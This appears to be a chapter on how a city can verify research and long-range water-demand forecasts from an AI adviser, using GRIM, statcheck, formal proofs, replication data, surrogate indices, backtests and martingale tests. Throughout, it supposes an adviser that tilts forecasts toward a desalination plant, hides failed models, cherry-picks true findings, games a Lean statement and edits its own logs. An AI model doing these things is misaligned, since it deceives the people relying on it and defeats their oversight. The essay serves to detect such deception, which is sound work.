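According to the study, 20 households rated how likely they were to install garden sprinklers, on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5, and the mean was 3.48. No set of answers could produce that mean, because whole-number answers add up to a whole number, and a whole number divided by 20 is always a multiple of 0.05. The closest possible means are 3.45, from a total of 69, and 3.50, from a total of 70.

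The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks whether a reported mean of whole-number answers is possible given the number of answers. The checker multiplies the mean by the number of answers, takes the whole numbers on either side of the result, divides each by the number of answers, and sees whether either rounds to the reported mean. *The GRIM Test* examined 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and found 71 that could be tested. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

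The check is sound only if the user knows how many answers went into the mean. If 21 households replied, a total of 73 gives 3.476, which rounds to 3.48. If 20 households each answered four questions and the study averaged all 80 answers, a total of 278 gives 3.475, which also rounds to 3.48. A user who finds an impossible mean should therefore ask about the sample before suspecting an error or misconduct. According to *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such techniques, impossible means usually come from carelessness and only rarely from dishonesty.

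The GRIM test is more likely to catch a made-up mean when the sample is small. With 20 whole-number answers, a mean reported to two decimal places can have only 20 of the 100 possible decimal endings, so a mean with random decimals fails 80% of the time. With 50 answers it fails half the time, and with 100 or more it always passes. In *Statistical heartburn*, critics of four papers about pizza from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab could test almost every mean, because nearly all the groups had fewer than 100 members. A fabricator can pass the test by inventing whole-number answers and averaging them.

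### Recomputing the statistics

The study also compares 20 households in the new suburbs with 20 elsewhere and reports "*t*(38) = 1.90, *p* = .03". Here *t* is the difference between the two group means divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance, and 38 is the number of households minus two. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

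The *t* value and degrees of freedom determine the *p* value. For a *t* of 1.90 and 38 degrees of freedom, *p* is about 0.065, so the result isn't significant after all. The free program statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, finds results in the standard format and recomputes them this way. It labels a mismatch "gross" if the correction could change whether the result is significant, as it does here.

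*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports that about half of the articles in eight major psychology journals with results statcheck could read contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and about 13% contained a grossly inconsistent one. On average, 10.6% of the *p*-values in an article were inconsistent and 1.6% were grossly inconsistent.

Some mismatches have an innocent explanation. If the adviser had decided in advance to count only differences in one direction, the correct *p*-value would be half of 0.065, or 0.0325, which rounds to the reported 0.03. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck flagged more than 83% of real inconsistencies and passed more than 96% of correct results. At the bottom of both ranges, if 10 in every 100 *p*-values are wrong,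 the program flags 8.3 of the wrong ones and 3.6 of the correct ones, so about 30% of its warnings are false alarms.

Any AI system that can write the study can also run both tests before submitting it, so passing them shows little more than that the system checked its arithmetic. The city has to ask for the data to learn more.

### What individual records reveal

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, spent years looking for false data in clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on his examination of 526 trials from February 2017 to March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and only the summary figures in the manuscript for the other 373. He called a trial a "zombie" if he judged that false data had fatally flawed it.

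| | With individual patient data (153 trials) | Without it (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which he found false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Trials that he judged to be zombies | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The trials were not assigned to these two groups at random, so if editors were more likely to request data for trials that already looked suspicious, that accounts for part of the gap. Carlisle also relied on his own judgement, and he knew which trials had supplied data. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless many problems don't show up in summaries. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, a later study of trials submitted to the same journal, Bramley (2024) also concluded that identifying a problem trial often depends on having the patients' records. The problem trials were hard to tell from the others, except that they came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors.

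Fabrication is easier to detect in records because invented data has to meet more conditions. Suppose the adviser surveyed only ten households and copied their rows to make twenty. The mean would look ordinary, but anyone who sorted the spreadsheet would see the duplicates. With more columns, the fabricator also has to get more relationships between them right. If each extra column gave the city an independent check with only a 0.3 probability of catching the fabrication, five extra columns would catch it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

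To strengthen its checks, the city should therefore ask the adviser for the records every time, so that a request doesn't signal suspicion and a refusal stands out. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that the editors of *Anaesthesia* tried this for nine months from June 2023, asking for anonymised patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial they sent to reviewers.

A highly capable adviser could invent a whole spreadsheet that passes every internal test, for example by simulating each household in detail. But if the spreadsheet includes meter numbers, the water company can compare the reported consumption with its own readings, as Markopolos compared Madoff's account with the exchange's totals.

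### Reproducing what is already known

The next step is to compare the conclusion with established results. A new theory has to give nearly the same answers as an old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one, though it can differ elsewhere. Physicists call a version of this requirement the correspondence principle.

Einstein's theory of relativity is a good example. In Newton's physics, an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². In Einstein's, with *c* for the speed of light, it has

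*mc*²(1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1) = ½*mv*²(1 + ¾*v*²/*c*² + …).

The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed the first correction is ¾ × 10⁻⁸, less than one part in a hundred million. Almost every measurement that had supported Newton's formula therefore supported Einstein's too.

The same example shows how weak this check can be. Newton's formula also agrees with the measurements people had made at low speeds, but it is badly wrong at high speeds. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it gives a kinetic energy of 0.405*mc*², while the true figure is 1.294*mc*², more than three times as much. Agreement with known results can't show which of two theories is right in cases where their predictions differ and nobody has taken measurements.

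Long-term forecasts often depend on conditions that past data don't cover. The city can require any model of water demand to reproduce its metered consumption for the past twenty years. But the adviser could add a term that increases demand only on days above 42°C, a temperature the city has never recorded. The term is zero for every day in the record, so it doesn't affect the fit. In the hotter summers of the 2040s, it can add as much demand as the adviser likes.

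### How reliable the established results are

If a new conclusion disagrees with an older result, that counts against the new conclusion only to the extent that the older result is reliable. Researchers repeat published studies with new evidence to find out how often the findings hold up. The largest recent effort in the social sciences is SCORE, which was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and grew to include 865 researchers.

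In the replication part of the project, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49.3% of the replications produced a statistically significant result with the original pattern, 9.7% produced a significant result with an opposing pattern, and 40.4% showed no significant effect. The median correlation between the variables fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, therefore fell from about 6% to about 1%.

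Earlier projects had similar results. According to The New York Times (2026), psychologists who repeated 100 studies in the early 2010s matched the original results 39% of the time, and fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology held up.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false. Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, which are more likely than average to have benefited from luck, so some decline was inevitable. Circumstances also change. If a 2009 experiment used a picture of President Obama because he was the sitting president, it isn't obvious whose picture a later version should use. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions. Small replication samples are a weaker explanation for the failures, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as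 the original.

We can work out what a conflict with such a result is worth. Suppose the adviser's conclusion and an established result can't both be true. Write *p* for the probability of the adviser's conclusion before anyone compares the two, and *r* for the probability of the established result. If the two were otherwise independent, ruling out the case where both are true leaves the adviser's conclusion with probability

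*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

| Probability that the established result is right (*r*) | Adviser's conclusion, starting from *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

A replication rate is a reasonable first estimate of the probability that a finding is true, though the two aren't quite the same. If the adviser disagrees with one unreplicated study from these journals, the city should trust the adviser somewhat less but not reject its conclusion for that reason alone. Disagreement with a result that many laboratories have confirmed should usually be enough to reject the conclusion. The city should therefore find out whether anyone has repeated a result before using it as an anchor.

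This check will sometimes lead a user to reject a true conclusion, and the most valuable advice from a more capable system may be advice that contradicts what experts believe. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof is correct, a user who relied on expert opinion would have wrongly rejected it. In mathematics, the adviser has a way to overcome that.

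### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it. A proof in Lean is a certificate, like the dual prices for the city's repair crews. This is the strongest check on a research conclusion, and its result does not depend on the adviser's motives or the opinions of experts.

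But a Lean proof, like the dual prices, covers only the problem as the adviser stated it. In the faulty desalination plan, the city had to draw about 22 million cubic metres from a reservoir that held 15 million. Suppose the city asks for a formal proof that the reservoir never falls below zero, and the adviser records the water in millions of cubic metres, using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 15 − 22 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that the level never falls below zero, even though the city would run out of water under this plan.

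The city can catch this trick by testing the statement on a case where it knows the answer. The theorem would also hold for a reservoir the size of a bathtub, so it can't be about whether the water runs out. Harder mathematics has fewer such cases, and without one, someone who understands both the subject and Lean has to read the definitions.

### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

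Lean proofs accompanied about 42% of the main results, by the repository's count, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the figure at about a third. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

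Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Human readers find such errors too, but much more slowly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one with a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT was concerned about the majority that Lean had not checked. He expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

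Some results came with formal proofs, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts can check this for a famous conjecture by comparing a few definitions, but there might be no agreed version of an obscure question that the model may have posed itself.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Take

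*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. A faulty proof factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². We can see that this is wrong by setting *x* = 0, because *p*(0) is 1 and the product is −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a proof that Lean accepted. So the theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the proof on the page was still wrong.

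They then examined a much more important result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments.

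Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Once an expert has confirmed the statement in the Lean version, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on it. But the formal proof doesn't establish the paper's four-derivative bound, which matters to anyone who wants to use that bound in another problem.

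Users will soon be able to ask for formal proofs much more often. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so. Even established mathematical results therefore contain mistakes, though these were all correctable.

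These checks don't help if the adviser withholds the proof. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. Mathematicians can't check the proof until the committee releases it.

### Experiments have no equivalent of Lean

Most of the research behind long-term advice is empirical, including research on AI itself. An experiment can't guarantee its conclusion the way a proof can, mainly because it can succeed by luck. Suppose an adviser attempts a thousand proofs and shows the user the only one that Lean accepts. The theorem is as true as if the first attempt had worked. Now suppose the adviser tests a thousand ideas that don't work and reports those with a *p*-value below 0.05. About 50 of these false ideas will qualify by chance.

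An automated research system might test 100 ideas, 10 of which work. If it analyses each idea once, detects 80% of those that work, and has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting each of the others, it reports 8 true findings and, on average, 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones, so 36% of its findings are false. If it instead analyses each idea in five independent ways and reports the best result, the chance of wrongly reporting a useless idea rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which gives about 20 false findings. Even if the system then detects all 10 ideas that work, two thirds of its findings are false.

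The same thing can happen when an AI system develops another AI system. Suppose the water company's forecasting model has an average error of 10%, and the adviser trains ten new models to try to improve on it. None of them is really better, but their measured errors on the test data vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the ten will have a measured error of about 8.5%. The adviser reports that its new method reduces the error from 10% to 8.5%, and doesn't mention the other nine models.

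If the city runs the winning model on the same test data, it will get 8.5% again. Researchers call this reproducibility, and distinguish it from replicability, which requires new data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, which describes another part of SCORE, reports that most results can be reproduced when the data and code are available, but that most papers still don't share them. If a result can't be reproduced, something is wrong with it, or at least with its documentation. But reproducing the 8.5% wouldn't show that it was due to luck. For that, the city would have to test the model on meter readings the adviser has never seen, where the error would be about 10%.

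Rerunning the analysis also misses other faults. If some of the test readings were also in the training data, the model may have memorised them. If the adviser spent weeks adjusting its own method and an hour setting up the old one, the comparison is unfair. If it tried several measures of error and reported only the most flattering, the final table will not show it. The calculations in the finished paper are correct in every case, so finding these faults requires checking the code and the record of what the adviser tried.

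The adviser shouldn't keep that record. If the experiments run on the city's own computers, the city can log every run automatically and see that there were ten models. A dishonest adviser that left nine models out of the paper could just as easily delete them from a log it kept itself. People select results too. Bramley found evidence that researchers submitting clinical trials may have reported outcomes selectively and adjusted analyses until the results became significant.

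### Misleading with true findings

Selection can mislead even when every published result is correct. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and its release covered 372 of them. That is about 9%, or about 6% if we count only the problems that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved. Someone who saw only the manuscripts could easily think that the model solves most of the problems it attempts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant enough, so the remaining problems may include some minor successes as well as failures. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, which would show what kinds of problem are difficult for it.

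Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions the manuscripts answered, because the questions were so specialised or went against expert opinion. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. That is harmless in pure mathematics, where it only adds another true theorem, but when the questions are about a decision, whoever chooses them can influence the answer.

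Suppose four well-replicated findings bear on the city's demand for water. Population growth and hotter summers each make high demand more likely, while efficient appliances and smart meters each make it less likely. Before taking any of them into account, the city puts the probability of high demand at 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3. Each of the first two findings multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each of the other two multiplies them by 2/3. If the findings are independent, all four together leave the odds where they started:

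2/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/3, a probability of 0.4.

An adviser that wants a desalination plant can report only the first two:

2/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3/2, a probability of 0.6.

This is the tilted forecast again, but now all the findings behind it are true. The means are possible, the *p*-values are correct, and the raw data matches the meter readings. Other researchers have replicated both results. The adviser could also prove its calculation in Lean, because two findings that each multiply the odds by 1.5 do raise a probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

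To prevent this, the city can write down its questions before the research starts and require an answer to each. It can also open a fresh session, ask for the best-replicated evidence that demand will be low, and add the results to the calculation. Both methods work if someone at the city has heard of smart meters, or if the adviser answers honestly when asked for the opposing case. If only the adviser knows about the most important finding, nobody at the city can write a question about it.

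## Checking predicted consequences as events arrive

Even if an adviser leaves smart meters out of its study, they will still affect the city's water use. If its forecast of high demand is wrong, the meter readings will eventually show it. But the city has to choose a plan now, and it can't measure 2046 demand until 2046. It therefore needs predictions it can check much sooner.

### Recording early predictions

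The city starts by asking what it would see in the next few years if demand were going to be high, and what it would see otherwise. Suppose it settles on one sign: by 2031, average daily use has risen by at least 5%. The adviser says that the chance of this is 0.7 if demand is going to be high in 2046 and 0.2 if it isn't. Its overall probability for the sign then follows from its forecast of high demand:

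- Honest adviser: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40
- Tilted adviser: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

The sign's two conditional probabilities differ by 0.5, so a tilt of 0.20 in the forecast for 2046 causes an error of 0.10 in the forecast for 2031. If a sign were equally likely whatever the outcome in 2046, the tilt would cause no error in the 2031 forecast. An adviser with something to hide would suggest signs like that, so the city should choose the signs itself.

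For an event that could happen in any year, a formula can give the early prediction. If the chance is *f* each year, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. An adviser that gives a severe drought a 46% chance within twenty years implies a chance of about 3% each year and about 14% within five years. If it thinks most of the risk comes later, it should say so in advance.

As before, each prediction needs a date, an exact measure and a named source. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for example if nobody reliably measures the variable any more. The city should name a second source in case the first stops publishing.

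Finally, before the council votes, the city saves the predictions where the adviser can't edit them. An adviser that never committed to a number can describe a 3% rise in use as the start of a boom or as a temporary lull, whichever suits its plan.

### Using early indicators in place of distant outcomes

Sometimes an early indicator can replace the distant outcome in the calculation. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome, called a *surrogate index*. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), some technology companies simply measure a change's effect on a metric over a short period, often about a week, and multiply that effect by a conversion factor.

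Suppose the city has chosen leak repair and wants to know whether a new pipe lining will keep leakage within target for twenty years. It picks districts at random, lines the pipes in some and patches them as usual in the others. After two years, 80% of the lined districts are watertight, compared with 50% of the patched ones. Records from other cities show that 70% of districts that were watertight two years after a repair stayed within target for twenty years, as did 20% of the rest. The estimated long-term success rates are

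- lining: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60
- patching: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

So the city can estimate after two years that lining improves long-term success by 15 percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this calculation. First, there must be no hidden differences between the lined and the patched districts, which choosing at random ensures. Second, once we know whether a district was watertight after two years and its other recorded features, knowing which repair it had must not help us predict the outcome in year twenty. This is called the *surrogacy* assumption. Third, the relationship between the outcomes in year two and year twenty must be the same here as in the older records.

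Surrogacy fails if the lining deteriorates after a decade. If only 40% of the watertight lined districts stay within target, the lining's long-term success rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The lining then looks better than patching for years but turns out worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this reversal the surrogate paradox and also describes a less obvious failure. A well-run district may fix its leaks quickly and also look after its pipes for decades. The older records then make a watertight start look more helpful than it is, so the estimate of 15 points is too high.

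The method can work when these assumptions hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared actual revenue over 18 months with the surrogate index's predictions. After the first month of data, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. By contrast, choosing a policy to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. But a similar test over twenty years needs records that began at least twenty years ago, and those describe the pipes and climate of that time.

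The link between early and late outcomes also gives a misaligned adviser somewhere to put its tilt. In the demand forecast, it could give the 2031 sign a probability of 0.40, just as the honest adviser does. It could then claim that high demand has a 0.9 chance if the sign appears and a 0.4 chance if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

The forecast for 2046 contains the full bias, and the city can't detect it from the 2031 reading. The city needs evidence about the link between early and later growth, such as how often early growth continued in other cities.

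### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few people have recorded forecasts over such long periods and then scored them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) did so in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists in world politics estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

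On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. Forecasting the overall frequency of such events for every question would have scored about 0.08. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. They scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, while forecasting the overall frequency would have scored about 0.13.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a commentary by the same team, measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The score is how often an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't, when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would score 0.5. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

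These results show that useful forecasts over 25 years are possible, but they rest on very little data. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, of the countries on the list, became declared nuclear powers. One group had 13 members, 4 of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, and the other had 34, 11 of them specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also chose variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They add that the specialists' advantage would soon have disappeared if Iran had acquired the bomb and led others in the region to do the same.

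Demand for water also changes slowly, so a good forecast for 2046 may be possible. But expertise helped with only one of the two subjects, so the city should look at the adviser's record on water demand in particular.

### Testing AI forecasters on past events

An AI adviser has no twenty-year record, so testers often use a *backtest*, in which they ask a model to forecast, as of a past date, events whose outcomes are now known. For example, the city could ask for a forecast of 2026 demand using only what was known in 2006. But the model's training data may include the answer. Telling the model to ignore information from after 2006 doesn't solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably identify which period their information comes from.

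*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also describes several less obvious ways the answer can leak. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could be known by 2025, and a model that knows the date of the test can deduce that answer. In one set of test questions, the answers to at least 3.8% could be deduced because the event had resolved early, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

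Search engines also leak later information, even when the tester restricts the dates. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Models' stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o responded that it had no information from after October 2023, but when the testers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the date of a summit that month. It might have guessed the date, because newspapers had discussed the summit visit in advance.

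A small leak can improve a score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its value without the leak to the outcome. The squared error then falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)². If the forecast without the leak was 0.4 and the event happened, the squared error is 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, reduces the error to 0.09. That reduction is three quarters of what the forecaster would gain by knowing the outcome.

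Zhang and Stadie show that testers can't detect leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, which is the usual method. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which testers would normally take as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that a model's training data is legitimately more useful for predicting the months just after it ends than later ones. To measure a leak, a tester needs outside information, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

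Backtests can also reward gambling. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 0.5 each time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One who picks a winner and answers every question 0 or 1 to match scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The gambler's average is worse, at 0.5, but the gambler still gets the best score half the time. City water forecasts may be correlated in the same way, because a national boom would raise demand nearly everywhere.

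The safest test is to record forecasts of future events and check them as the events occur. Even a perfect backtest, which uses past events, would measure only the adviser's ability and not its honesty, because an adviser that would exaggerate water demand to get a desalination plant built in 2027 has no reason to exaggerate the demand for 2019.

### Honest forecasts don't drift

While the city waits, it can learn from how the forecast changes. An honest forecast may rise or fall, but the adviser should not expect it to do either on average. If the adviser expects to say 0.7 next year, it already has reason to say 0.7 today. If πₜ is the forecast at time *t*, then the average of πₜ₊₁, given everything known at time *t*, should equal πₜ. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*.

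The 2031 sign shows how a tilt breaks the rule. Both advisers below update correctly from where they started:

| | Honest adviser | Tilted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of high demand in 2026 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Forecast in 2031 if the sign appears | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Forecast in 2031 if it doesn't | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average forecast in 2031 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The last row uses the true probability of the sign, 0.40, and the tilted forecast falls by about 0.05 on average. The adviser's own figures imply no average change, because it gives the sign a probability of 0.50, and 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.60, which is the starting forecast. Its forecasts are coherent, but the sign appears less often than they imply.

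One city sees only one revision, to 0.84 or to 0.36, and an honest adviser that started at 0.6 could have made either. The drift shows up only across many forecasts, and only if the adviser updates properly. An adviser that kept finding reasons to return to 0.6 would hide the drift until the outcome arrived.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turned the martingale rule into a test that works without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. It defines the *uncertainty* of a forecast π as π(1 − π), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, and *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster with a correct starting point, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting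 closer to certainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a change from π to π′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

On average π′ equals π, so the right-hand side averages zero. When the honest adviser revises its forecast in 2031, the average movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, and uncertainty also falls by 0.06 on average, from 0.24 to 0.18. The tilted adviser's forecast moves by 0.24 either way, so its movement is 0.24², or about 0.058, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.048 on average.

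If a forecast continues until the outcome is known, the final uncertainty is zero, so the average movement should equal the uncertainty at the start. A forecast of 0.6 starts with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose the true chance is 0.4 and the adviser keeps saying 0.6 until the outcome arrives. The average movement is then

0.4 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.064 + 0.216 = 0.28,

which is about 17% too much.

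A tilted forecast doesn't always move too much, though. Suppose high demand would arrive as a sudden surge, while low demand would only become apparent as years passed without one. In the low-demand case, the forecast falls from 0.6 to 0 in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost nothing. In the high-demand case, its movement averages 0.4. The overall average is about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, well below 0.24, so someone looking only for excess movement would miss the tilt.

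The test also can't detect a bad revision from a forecast of 0.5, because the right-hand side of the equation is zero whenever π is 0.5. Nor is it much use on a single series of forecasts. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a city that watched one forecast start at 0.6 could reject it at the 5% level only if its movement exceeded about 2.64. If that movement were spread evenly over twenty annual revisions, the forecast would have to change by more than 0.36 every year. The city could never reject a single forecast for moving too little.

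The test finds real faults when there are many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two amounts were nearly equal once they had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. A later experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most evidence about a long-term forecast is weak, such as one more year of meter readings.

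### Drift in language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, for predictable drift in their beliefs as they reasoned about forecasting questions, disputed opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how confident the models were at each step. The paper then measured how strongly the starting belief predicted the change in belief, using a slope that is zero for an honest reasoner.

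When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. High beliefs tended to rise further relative to low ones, so reasoning reinforced what the models already believed. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for disputed opinions. A slope of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 0.5 higher than another, its next change will be 0.05 higher on average. On the forecasting questions, combinations with larger slopes tended to be less accurate.

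Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They had five newer models choose chemistry and biology experiments, see the results, and choose again. The models changed their beliefs too much at every step, most of all when the first data came in. The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues studied how models reason without new evidence, while Akke and colleagues kept supplying it. But a city can't apply one standard correction to a model's forecasts if the direction of the error depends on the task.

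Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in both tests. If a reading of the model's belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, so random error looks like overreaction. If each annual forecast the city receives has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors add about 0.10 over twenty revisions to a movement that should average 0.24, and an honest adviser would appear to overreact by about 40%. The city can reduce the error by asking in several fresh sessions each year and averaging the answers.

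### How many outcomes it takes to find a tilt

Suppose an adviser states a probability *p*₀ for each of many similar, independent events whose true probability is *p*₁. The city wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest adviser and an 80% chance of catching the tilted one. If it looks for a tilt in only one direction, the number of outcomes it needs is about

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

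| What the adviser does | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| States 0.6 for high demand when the truth is 0.4 | 38 |
| States 0.5 for the 2031 sign when the truth is 0.4 | 153 |
| States 0.50 for leak repair succeeding when the truth is 0.55 | 617 |
| States 0.6 instead of 0.4 on one forecast in twenty, and is honest on the rest | about 15,000 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. In the last row, the city pools all the forecasts, so a tilt of 0.2 on one in twenty of them shifts the average by only 0.01.

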